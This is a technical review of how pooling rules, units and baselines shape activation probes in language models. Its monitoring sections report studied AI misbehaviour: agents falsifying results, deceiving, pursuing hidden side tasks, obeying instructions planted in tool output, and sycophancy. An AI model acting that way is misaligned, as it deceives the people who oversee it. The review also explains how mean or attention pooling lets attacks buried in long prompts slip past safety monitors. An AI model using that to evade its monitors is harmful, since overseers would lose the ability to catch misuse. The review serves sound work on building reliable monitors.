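*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared the last token's score with the maximum token score in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It tested truthfulness, using true and false answers to trick questions, and sentiment, using 2,000 restaurant and business reviews. The last token's score did better in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. But the comparison favored the last token because the direction was fitted to last-token activations.

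Hazenoot and colleagues found no single best pooling rule for detecting whether a sentence was about a company's environmental, social or governance practices. They tested four models, using 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. They fitted a classifier at every layer except the earliest and combined the scores. On environmental sentences, the probe on Qwen-3-8B had an accuracy of 0.951 with the last token, 0.950 with the maximum and 0.942 with the mean. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the three rules are nearly tied. On social sentences, the maximum was the most accurate rule in all four models. In Qwen-3-8B it reached 0.922, against 0.911 for the mean and 0.903 for the last token.

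These last-token results may not apply to ordinary text. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt that asked about the topic and often ended with words like "Final answer:". At the last token, the model was therefore about to answer the same question the probe was meant to answer.

The wording of that prompt affected the last-token probe more than the mean-pooled probe. Across seven prompts about governance, accuracy varied by 3 to 5 percentage points for the last-token probe and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for the mean-pooled probe, depending on the model. Two pooling rules can therefore have similar accuracy with one prompt but differ in how much their accuracy changes with another.

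None of these comparisons includes a rule that learns how much weight to give each token. Sarfati and colleagues, who probed language models making forecasts, used attention pooling and covariance pooling as well as the mean. Learned rules could change results substantially even where the mean and the last token give similar results, because both fixed rules could miss the same information.

### Is the maximum a poor rule?

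Max pooling ranked fifteenth in PoolBench and lost all six comparisons in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. This seems to contradict Goldberg and colleagues' finding that the clearest evidence of a concept lies in the few highest-scoring tokens. That finding would suggest that a rule that takes the highest score should do well.

However, these studies tested different things. Goldberg and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens. Agarwal took the largest value of each coordinate across a passage, so the highest-scoring token may have had little influence on the result. The probing and steering paper used the maximum token score, but with its last-token direction. A single misleadingly high score elsewhere in the text can change that maximum.

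The concepts also differ. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether a concept occurs anywhere in a text or image, whereas academic tone and bureaucratic language run through a whole passage. In the toy model, the mean performs better when evidence is spread that widely.

PoolBench offers some support for this explanation. For numerical precision, the positive passages are research abstracts and the negative ones are news passages with no digits, so a few tokens can be enough to tell them apart. In Llama, the maximum scores 0.993 on this concept, the highest of all 19 rules, while the mean scores 0.977. On academic tone, the maximum scores 0.884 and the mean scores above 0.999. But in Gemma, the maximum scores 0.999 on academic tone, so it can also work well when a concept is widely spread.

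Text length may also matter. The maximum did well on the single sentences used by Hazenoot and colleagues, and the toy model predicts that noise causes less trouble in short texts. Toxicity is a counterexample. Its passages can be as short as 15 to 30 tokens, yet in Llama the maximum scores 0.775 and the mean 0.905.

The findings are therefore compatible, but they don't show whether the maximum works well with a suitable direction. A researcher could test this by estimating one direction from tokens labelled for the concept and another from whole passages, then scoring the same texts with each direction, using both the mean and the maximum over tokens. The texts would need to include some concepts that occur in a few words and some that run throughout. If the maximum still did worse than the mean on concepts that occur in a few words, even with the direction from labelled tokens, that result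 would conflict with Goldberg and colleagues' findings.

### When the rule changes the story

Changing the pooling rule can change what a researcher concludes about a model, even if it barely affects accuracy. In *Attentional White Bear*, a suppressed concept looks like a brief effect in the early layers when read at the last token, which suggests that the model soon discards it. Mean pooling makes the effect look lasting, which suggests that the model keeps the concept throughout.

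The last-token and mean results could both be correct, because they describe different tokens. The last token's activation helps the model choose its next word, so a concept that the model should not mention could fade there but remain at earlier tokens, where the mean would still pick it up. If the average includes the words that name the concept, some of the lasting effect may come from those words. Plotting the scores by token and layer, with the naming words left out, would show whether the concept also persists at other tokens. Until then, the claim that the concept disappears after the early layers is supported only for the last token.

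The pooling rule also affects claims about how much of a concept a text contains, as Hazenoot and colleagues showed with ten-sentence paragraphs. For environmental content in Gemma-4-31B, mean scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of relevant sentences, compared with 0.80 for scores from the last token, the rule chosen for classifying single sentences.

Pooling rules with similar accuracy can still classify the same text differently. Two rules that are each 95% accurate would disagree on 10% of texts if they never misclassified the same text. Studies that report only accuracy or AUROC don't show how often the rules disagree.

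The claim that a concept can be decoded at all is usually more stable. All the common rules score well above chance for the six easiest PoolBench concepts and most of the middle group, with conditionality the clear exception. One successful rule is enough to show that a concept can be decoded, so a failure under the mean shows only that this probe did not decode the concept from the mean.

However, a researcher who tries many rules could get a high score by luck. If 19 rules were independent and contained no information, the best would score about 0.53 on a test the size of PoolBench's. Conditionality's 0.81 is far above that, so luck can't explain it. It is still unclear whether the probe detected conditional wording or the way the passages ended.

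## How does the pooling rule affect probes used as safety monitors?

The choice between common pooling rules can determine whether a safety monitor works, even though it usually makes little difference to average AUROC. A safety monitor scores a model's inputs or outputs during use and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In Google DeepMind's tests on very long prompts, a mean-pooled probe missed 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, while a probe that pooled over short windows missed 3%.

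### Short passages and rare alarms

A monitor for deception or misuse often has to find a short passage in a long exchange. It also has to keep false alarms rare, because most exchanges are harmless and each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or blocks a legitimate user. AUROC measures this poorly because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

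*AgentDecept* (2026) probed for falsification by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a more extreme result. A probe on mean activations predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case, and set the threshold so that safe attempts would cause a false alarm in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Grouping the attempts makes the 5% limit stricter, because each attempt is another chance of a false alarm.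 The 38 cases were also just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

A low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless examples to set. To be confident that the rate is at most α, with a chance δ of being wrong, Gao shows that a researcher needs at least

m = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless examples. For δ = 0.05, this is 59 examples for a 5% false-alarm rate and 299 for a 1% rate. With exactly that many, the threshold has to be the highest score among them.

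### Deception and high-stakes probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built deception probes that scored each reply by the mean of its token scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes and reuses their method. The Apollo team fitted logistic regression to activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using pairs of texts with the same true statement as the reply but different opening instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. On role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie, the probe had an AUROC of 0.964. The mean suits this kind of test because each reply as a whole is either honest or deceptive.

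Pooling may matter little for such replies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes trained with different instructions, datasets, layers and sets of response tokens. The choice of tokens, such as the first five or all but the last five, explained 0.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 70.6%. However, the study varied which tokens entered the score, not how the probe combined them, and AUROC can hide large differences at low false-alarm rates.

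McKenzie and colleagues tested their six pooling rules for probes that detect high-stakes conversations on unfamiliar datasets, including real chats and medical notes. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them, while using the last token consistently did poorly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means did almost as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words revealed the stakes there, but that set had only 360 examples.

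Even the best probe missed most high-stakes texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter, where an alarm only leads to a closer check by a larger model.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares the last token, the mean and attention pooling on both concepts in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. On unfamiliar conversations labelled for stakes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with the mean, 0.755 with attention and about 0.69 with the last token. For deception, logistic regression scored 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token. A last-token probe fitted by difference of means reached 0.696, so the last token's weakness depended partly on how the probe was fitted.

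The same study also covers sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, and the ranking of the probes reversed. On unfamiliar arithmetic questions, the best probe read the last token and scored 0.879, while both mean-pooled probes came last. The replies all followed one template, so only the final word or number showed whether the model had agreed with a false claim, and averaging over the other tokens weakened that signal. The attention probe learned to focus on the decisive token, giving it 38% of the weight in one example.

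A mean also depends on which tokens it includes. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that appeared in both classes, and the researchers removed them because they diluted the signal.

### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In some of the tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, these requests come before, after or between large amounts of computer code. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained most of the probes, and set all the thresholds, on much shorter prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

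| Pooling rule | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| Maximum of windowed attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% |

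On short prompts, the pooling rules all missed between 9% and 15% of attacks, so testing only on short prompts would have hidden most of the difference between them.

The first two rows come close to isolating the pooling rule. The researchers trained a mean-pooled linear probe and then, for the second row, replaced the mean at test time with a moving average of the token scores:

mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁

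The final score is the largest mₜ. Half of the weight in mₜ falls on the current token and a quarter on the one before it, so this rule behaves much like a plain maximum. Switching to this rule cut missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.6%. The toy model predicts both errors when thresholds are set on short texts. The maximum of the noise grows with length, which causes false alarms, while the mean dilutes a short passage, which causes missed attacks. The researchers chose the best of 100 training runs and a new threshold for each rule, so the pooling rule wasn't the only difference in this comparison.

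Attention pooling should in theory help, since it can give the attack more weight than the code around it. But its weights have to sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so the attack's share can still shrink as the prompt gets longer. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens, each with 55 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack receives 86% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 ordinary tokens, but only 0.6% in a prompt with 900,000.

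In the Gemini researchers' tests, attention pooling gave no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed 88% of attacks. These results contradict their statement that it "overtriggers" on long contexts, meaning that it gives too many alarms. Dilution, which they also mention, fits the results much better.

Their first alternative, MultiMax, avoids dilution by taking maxima:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

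Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network transforms it, and each vₕ is a learned direction, called a head. Each head contributes the score of its highest-scoring token, and different heads can choose different tokens. Ordinary text can't lower these maxima, but a longer text can raise all of them. A version with 20 heads missed no attacks in long prompts but falsely flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

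The rule that the researchers chose for their further experiments combines attention with windows. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the largest:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with both sums over tokens t − 9 to t

The value vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is its attention weight. Rescaling the weights within each window prevents text outside it from diluting an attack. Averaging over ten tokens also makes a single misleading score less likely to cause an alarm.

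Plain attention did about as well as the windowed rule once its training data included long prompts. Its earlier failure therefore came from combining its pooling rule with short training texts, and the windowed rule's main advantage is that it avoided the resource-intensive training on long prompts.

Adding neutral text around an attack makes the prompt longer and the attack a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects for classifiers that read text instead of activations. One set of tests surrounds a harmful passage with neutral text, and a control set repeats the passage to fill the same length. If attention-pooled probes detected the repeated passages but missed the surrounded ones, the harmful passage's smaller share of the text, rather than the text's length, would explain the misses.

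Text length also matters outside cybersecurity. When Fujikawa and Sato looked for factual errors in models' answers, their max-pooled detector's advantage over probes that read a fixed token position was larger for long answers than for short ones.

### Scoring several windows

Pooling over windows can still cause false alarms on harmless text full of alarming terms, such as a conversation between biologists about pathogens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tries to make a probe depend on evidence from several parts of a text. The probe averages the token scores in every 16-token window, then averages the eight highest window scores. Training also penalises uneven window scores on harmless exchanges. The paper reports that this raised the detection rate for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons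 by 35.55% relative to strong baselines, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The gain from pooling alone looks smaller. On chemical weapons, He and colleagues measured log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false-alarm rates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the top eight windows scored 81.0%, compared with 78.9% for an earlier rule that favours the highest window and 70.1% for the windowed attention of the Gemini probes. The top-eight rule's scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across training runs, so its lead over the earlier rule is uncertain in that model. It also beat the earlier rule in the other two models, by 2.1 and 1.2 points.

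The rule also may not require evidence from several places. The windows in the published formula overlap, so one token with an extreme score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it. The eight highest windows can therefore all depend on that token. Using windows that don't overlap would test whether the rule's benefit comes from separate pieces of evidence.

On general high-stakes texts, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the method trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. He and colleagues suggest that these texts contain less sustained evidence, and that looser definitions of "high stakes" may also have contributed.

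The probe is trained on the average of its top eight window scores, but while a model is writing, the monitor uses a moving average of the window scores. The training rule therefore doesn't fully describe what the monitor measures.

### Asking a question before reading

Another way to find evidence in a long transcript is to bring it to a known position. After each of an agent's actions, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) inserts a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and an answer, then probes the model's activations over this exchange. Its simpler probes read only the last token of the exchange, while its larger ones combine all of the tokens. The score is the difference between the readings for an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No", which removes anything that affects both equally.

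On 14 scenarios in which some agents pursued a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The probe's performance can't be attributed to the question alone, because the probes were also more complex than earlier ones and their training data included about 163,000 transcripts.

The wording of the question also affects the reading. On a second set of longer agent runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task because less specific questions caused false alarms.

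### Probes on unfamiliar data

Pooling rules that perform almost equally well on familiar data can perform differently on new kinds of data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They scored each probe from 0 (chance) to 1 (the best possible ranking of the answers). On familiar data, probes scored 0.58 using the mean of the response tokens and 0.57 using the last response token. When the probes had trained only on a different kind of task, they scored 0.25 using the mean, 0.20 using a randomly chosen response token and 0.09 using the last token.

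A milder test left out the dataset being evaluated but kept similar ones. The mean scored 0.29, and the published averages imply about 0.31 for the last token. The mean therefore had an advantage only when the task itself changed.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that a different pooling rule worked best for harmful responses. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B and tested them first on that model's own responses, then on two smaller models' responses fed through Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the AUROCs.

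| Pooling rule | Own responses | Responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last token | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |

The mean scored best on the model's own responses, but its score dropped by 0.14 and 0.20 on the others. The maximum of rolling means, with a window of 16 tokens, dropped least. Training may explain part of this, since the mean and last-token probes were trained for 200 passes over their data and the other two for only one.

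The two studies disagree about the mean partly because they average different tokens. Stacey and colleagues' best rule uses only the response tokens, whereas Guan and colleagues also include the prompt. When Stacey and colleagues included the prompt, the mean's score fell to 0.33 on familiar data and to 0.07 on unfamiliar data, where the last response token scored 0.20. Describing a monitor as using "mean pooling" is therefore incomplete without saying which tokens it averages.

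Differences in AUROC also understate how much the pooling rule affected alarms. Guan and colleagues ran each probe repeatedly as a response grew and recorded whether it ever raised an alarm. On Qwen2.5-32B's own responses, pooling by the mean caught about 91% of harmful responses, as did pooling by the maximum of rolling means, but the mean gave 14 false alarms on 172 safe responses and the rolling maximum gave 3. On responses from the 1.5B model, the mean caught 2.4% of harmful responses and the rolling maximum caught 77%.

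Some of these thresholds were unreliable. For complete responses, Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate using 51 safe examples, while Gao's formula requires 299. The actual false-alarm rates were 3.9% for the mean and 6.8% for the rolling rule, so the rolling rule's higher detection rate (93% versus 90%) partly reflects a looser threshold.

### What "no deception detected" means

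When a deception monitor raises no alarm, an operator may conclude that it detected no deception. What the operator can infer depends on the pooling rule:

| Pooling rule | What the lack of an alarm establishes | What the text could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score stayed below the threshold. | A short passage with very high scores |
| Maximum | No single token scored above the threshold. | Slightly raised scores throughout |
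| Maximum over windows | No run of tokens of the chosen length averaged above the threshold. | Isolated high scores, or weak evidence spread over many windows |
| Attention | The weighted average stayed below the threshold. | A high-scoring passage that received little weight |
| Last token | The score at the final position stayed below the threshold. | Earlier evidence that the final activation does not carry |

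If a monitor uses the mean score, it could miss longer deceptive passages in longer texts. In the toy model, a threshold of 0.23 gave 1% false alarms on 100-token texts. If each deceptive token adds 4 to its score, about six of them raise the expected mean of a 100-token text to that threshold. At the same threshold, a 900,000-token text would need about 52,000.

The maximum supports a stronger conclusion about each token, but only relative to its threshold. If an operator raises the threshold to avoid false alarms on long texts, the absence of an alarm rules out only higher scores. For a windowed maximum, the conclusion also depends on the window length. With ten-token windows, equal weights and a threshold of 2, ten neighbouring tokens that each score 3 would cause an alarm, but a single token would have to score more than 20 if the others scored 0.

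These conclusions are about scores. To draw one about deception, the operator also needs to know how often the monitor misses deceptive texts of the same kind. The Gemini results show how much the miss rate can vary for cyberattacks. On long prompts, the mean-pooled probe raised no alarm for 99.1% of attacks and 99.5% of harmless prompts, so the absence of an alarm was almost no evidence that a prompt was harmless. The windowed attention probe raised no alarm for 3.0% of attacks and 98.8% of harmless prompts, so the absence of an alarm was strong evidence, at least for prompts like those in the test.

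## Does the reading depend on the unit and the baseline?

Even with the pooling rule fixed, changing the unit or baseline can affect which neurons a researcher names for a concept, whether the concept seems to grow or shrink during training, and whether a result looks better than chance. The unit determines what counts as a large difference, and the baseline is what the researcher subtracts or compares against.

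### Raw and standardised differences

A raw difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. Standardising divides the difference by the neuron's ordinary standard deviation, σ₀:

standardised difference = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / σ₀

This can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented neurons:

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
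|---|---|---|
| Mean without the concept | 0 | 3 |
| Mean with the concept | 0.5 | 8 |
| Ordinary standard deviation | 0.1 | 20 |
| Raw difference | 0.5 | 5 |
| Standardised difference | 5 | 0.25 |

Q's raw difference is ten times P's, but P's standardised difference is twenty times Q's. Both rankings can be useful. Later layers receive the raw activation, so Q's change could have more effect on the output. But we could use P to tell whether a single text contained the concept, while Q would be almost useless for this.

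Converting a single probe's scores to a common unit doesn't change the order of the texts, but the order can change when scores come from different probes or layers, or when each text has its own baseline. In the toy model, a 100-token text with a maximum score of 3.5 ranks below a 10,000-token text with a maximum of 4.2. The expected maxima for empty texts of those lengths are 2.5 and 3.9, so the short text ranks higher when each is measured from its baseline, at 1.0 compared with 0.3.

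### A baseline for Python's "for" loop

Wilam treats a reading of a neuron as a combination of the texts shown to the model and the rule that turns the resulting activations into one number. Wilam's method, the calibrated concept profile, specifies both. Wilam applied it to 188 Python constructs, such as "for" loops and the function "len", in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code. The model has 147,456 neurons, each of which produces one number per token.

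A program generates three sets of short prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its role, such as a "for" loop.
- Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment, a string or a variable name.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

The program chooses names, nesting and neighbouring statements at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files, and logs every choice. Wilam then reads each neuron at the construct's first token, standardises the activation using set C, and computes

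profile = mean of z over set A − mean of z over set B

Here z is the standardised activation. Set B is the baseline and set C supplies the unit. Without set B, a neuron that responds to every "for", even in comments, would count as a loop neuron.

A neuron's ordinary behaviour also depends on where in the prompt it is read. Wilam therefore measures the mean and standard deviation separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the token's class (one of four, such as keywords or symbols) and which fifth of the prompt it is in. Wilam calls these values the yardstick.

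### How large is the noise?

The standard deviation σ₀ is a unit for one neuron's response. To compare whole profiles, Wilam draws the prompts for sets A and B twice. These twin batteries share eight basic code shapes for each construct but have different names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the noise unit:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the profiles. The median similarity was 0.986, which gives a distance of 0.17. Two profiles with a similarity of 0.90 are 0.45 apart, or about 2.7 noise units.

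This unit is too small for setting confidence intervals, because the twin batteries share their code shapes. When Wilam used it to correct agreement between profiles for noise, the corrected value exceeded 1, the maximum for a true agreement, for about 150 of the 188 constructs. The paper instead computes its intervals by resampling the code shapes.

The distance between two probe directions can also be measured in units of estimation noise. *From Stories to Features* (2026) extracted 1,036 concept directions and estimated each one twice, from separate halves of its training stories. For every concept in all three models tested, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. This shows that the directions differ reliably, even similar ones such as warmth and empathy, which had a cosine similarity of 0.943 in Qwen3-8B. However, any quirk of the stories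 would appear in both halves, so the noise estimate would not include it.

The baseline examples can add noise, as with the random images used to compute Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. Their method reports the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector raises the network's output for that class. A share of 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) say in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a researcher could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just by drawing different random images.

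Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The reported share may still be noisy because it counts only whether each image's effect is positive, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of an effect close to zero. Averaging the share over several independent runs reduces this noise.

### Nine checks before a reading

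Wilam runs nine checks on a set of prompts and a model before reading any profile. These are the results for OpenCoder:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the twin batteries agree? | Median cosine similarity of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Do longer prompts change the profile? | A median of 2.4% of a construct's neurons are sensitive to length, but 55% for "with" |
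| Does a different mix of surroundings change it? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the confidence intervals wide enough? | Yes for the typical construct, but they are too narrow for 33 |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all eight constructs tested |
| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? (gate) | The real profile is at least 7.2 times the shuffled profiles' 95th percentile |
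| Do two halves of the same set produce a profile? (gate) | The real profile is at least 6.0 times their 95th percentile |
| Does the minimum allowed value of σ₀ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

The two gates are pass-or-fail tests. If a real profile doesn't exceed what shuffled labels or two halves of one set produce, Wilam's rule is not to interpret it. The other seven checks limit what a researcher may claim. For example, the result for different surroundings means profiles are comparable only if their prompts have the same mix of surroundings.

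Passing the gates rules out accidents of sampling and arithmetic, but the profile may still partly reflect constructs other than the one it is named for. The "with" statement passes both gates, but its A and B prompts contain different neighbouring constructs. Reweighting the B prompts to correct this moved its profile by 5.50 noise units and changed which neurons Wilam would name for it. The correction used only a fifth to a third of the prompts, so Wilam keeps the original profile and reports the problem as a restriction.

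### A coarser yardstick names different neurons

Wilam defines a construct's carriers as the 5% of neurons with the largest standardised responses. When Wilam merged some of the 20 kinds of position and standardised again, the new carriers overlapped with the old ones by a median of 0.73 to 0.87, depending on the merger. Redrawing the prompts usually changed the carriers less. For the merger with the largest effect, the overlap was lower than the agreement between twin batteries for 167 of the 169 constructs compared. A list of "neurons for the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it states how positions were grouped for standardisation.

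Removing the carriers from the network doesn't settle which yardstick is best, because the test favours neurons with large raw activations, and standardising is meant to discount raw size. Wilam set the carriers' activations to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token where Python's grammar fixes it. By the end of training, removing carriers chosen with the 20-part yardstick raised the prediction loss by a median of 0.40 more than removing random neurons. With a single yardstick for all positions, the figure was 0.73. The single yardstick selects more neurons whose activations are large only because of their position, and removing large activations tends to raise the loss more.

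The choice of unit can also reverse a claim about training. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, the raw size of the response to "for" fell from 184.5 to 96.0, while the standardised size rose from 239.6 to 251.5 because the neurons' ordinary spread had also shrunk. Across the 169 constructs, the raw size fell for 148 and the standardised size rose for 144. Wilam's rule is to use raw units to measure the size of a response and standardised units to identify the neurons.

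Some apparent effects of prompt length also came from changes in σ₀, because adding code before a construct often moves it into a later fifth of the prompt, where σ₀ is different. When Wilam kept the original σ₀, the share of length-sensitive neurons for "with" fell from 55% to 40%.

These results cover one programming language and one model, and the gates ran on only 31 constructs. OpenCoder's developers did not release its training data, so public Python served as a proxy for what is "ordinary" to the model. The prompts were short, with a median of 55 tokens, and Wilam read individual neurons instead of probe directions. No one has yet measured how much the conclusions drawn from a probe would change with the unit or baseline.

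### When one coordinate dominates

For probes, the choice of unit can affect the direction itself. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for four concepts, including sad versus happy and bored versus interested, in eight language models. They divided each coordinate of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance:

wⱼ = (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ) / σⱼ²

σⱼ is squared because the probe multiplies this weight by a raw activation. One σⱼ standardises the difference between the class means, and the other standardises the activation.

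Without this step, the separation between a concept's two poles collapsed or reversed sign over ranges of layers. Where it reversed, the probe would have scored sad texts as happier than happy ones. The normalisation was necessary only for the probes in Google's Gemma 3 models and the "interest" probe in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Martorell and Bianchi attribute the failure in Gemma to one coordinate that holds a large share of the variance. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two coordinates. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and the concept raises it by 1. The second has a standard deviation of 100, and the concept doesn't affect it. With 20 training examples per pole, chance could easily produce a difference of 30 in the second coordinate. The raw difference of means is then (1, 30), and the two poles differ on new texts by only 0.0003 standard deviations of the probe's score. Dividing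 each coordinate of the difference by its variance gives (1, 0.003), which separates the poles by 0.96 standard deviations. If the second coordinate happened to differ in the opposite direction in the new texts, the raw probe would rank the poles backwards.

Researchers had seen this problem in older models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" accounted for most of the variation in similarity between activations. Removing one could completely change which tokens looked alike, but these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour. The paper therefore recommends correcting for them, for example by standardising the activations, before analysing similarity.

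A dominant coordinate doesn't always spoil a probe. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found a coordinate with 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, but only one of Martorell and Bianchi's four probes needed the normalisation in that model. The damage probably depends on whether the estimated difference between the poles is large in that coordinate. Comparing the raw and normalised probes on held-out texts is a quick way to check whether a probe is affected.

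Even after the direction is fixed, the reported size of a shift depends on which scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate their own happiness, interest and so on, and measured how far each question moved the matching probe's score. The median shift was 3.1 standard deviations, based on the spread of scores at the start of ordinary replies. Scores after the question typically had only a fifth of that spread, so using their standard deviation would make the same shift about 15. The claim also depends on the baseline. A question about the length of the last reply moved the scores by 3.1 as well, so the shift is not evidence that asking about a feeling has a special effect on that feeling's score.

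### What random directions can show

A comparison with random directions can make a poor-looking result more convincing. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Gemma 2 27B to repeat a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. Hollowell estimated directions for 171 emotions from 205,200 short stories written by Claude, then searched 47,274 other documents for the token that scored highest on each direction. For 51.5% of the emotion directions, this token was structural, meaning a number, punctuation mark, space or function word. The same was true of 66.0% of 200 random directions, so the emotion directions peaked on words with content more often than random directions did.

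The peaks are not independent, since eight of the ten directions in the joy family peaked on the same token. The gap of 14.5 percentage points is therefore weaker evidence than the nearly three standard errors it would be if the peaks were independent.

Beating random directions also doesn't show that the top token is where the text expresses the emotion. Among the highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the name of the emotion, but the peak fell on that word in only nine of them. Many peaks fell on digits in placeholders such as "NAME_1", which one data source uses to hide people's names. Hollowell found that the directions do tend to score high across emotional passages, which is a reason to prefer a window of tokens to the single maximum.

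In other cases, comparison with random directions weakens a result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which people looked for a common pattern among the sentences that scored highest on a coordinate of BERT. They found one for 80% of the coordinates, 82% of random directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences. The 80% is far above the rate for random sets of sentences, but it is weak evidence that the coordinates are meaningful, because the rate for random directions was about the same. Sentences that score high on the same direction tend to be alike, whether or not the direction represents a concept the model uses.

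A random direction is also a weak baseline in some tests. In a space of d dimensions, its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/d, which is about 0.0002 for 4,096 dimensions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that removing a concept's direction had a median effect over 1,200 times that of removing a random one in Gemma models, and over 2,300 times in another group of models. The paper warns against comparing these ratios because they vary with network width.

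A baseline is harder to beat when it keeps more of the original procedure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes two such baselines. One uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations, to test whether any typical direction would have the effect. The other repeats the fit with shuffled labels, to test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* that the verdict can depend on this choice. Steering Qwen3-14B with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy raised their measure of the behaviour by 4.23. They then tried 320 random directions of each of three kinds, scaling every one to change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

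| How they drew the random directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Directions with a larger effect than 4.23 | Directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Within the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| The real method, but with the two texts in each training pair swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

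At the strict significance level set in advance, the real direction's average effect beat those of the first two kinds of random direction, but not those of the directions from swapped pairs. The four random directions with larger effects all had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real one. The differences within the training pairs mostly lie along one line, so swapping some pairs often produces a direction close to the original or its opposite. That the real direction did not beat these near-copies is therefore weak evidence that its effect is unrelated to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the random directions resemble the real one, which takes one line of linear algebra.

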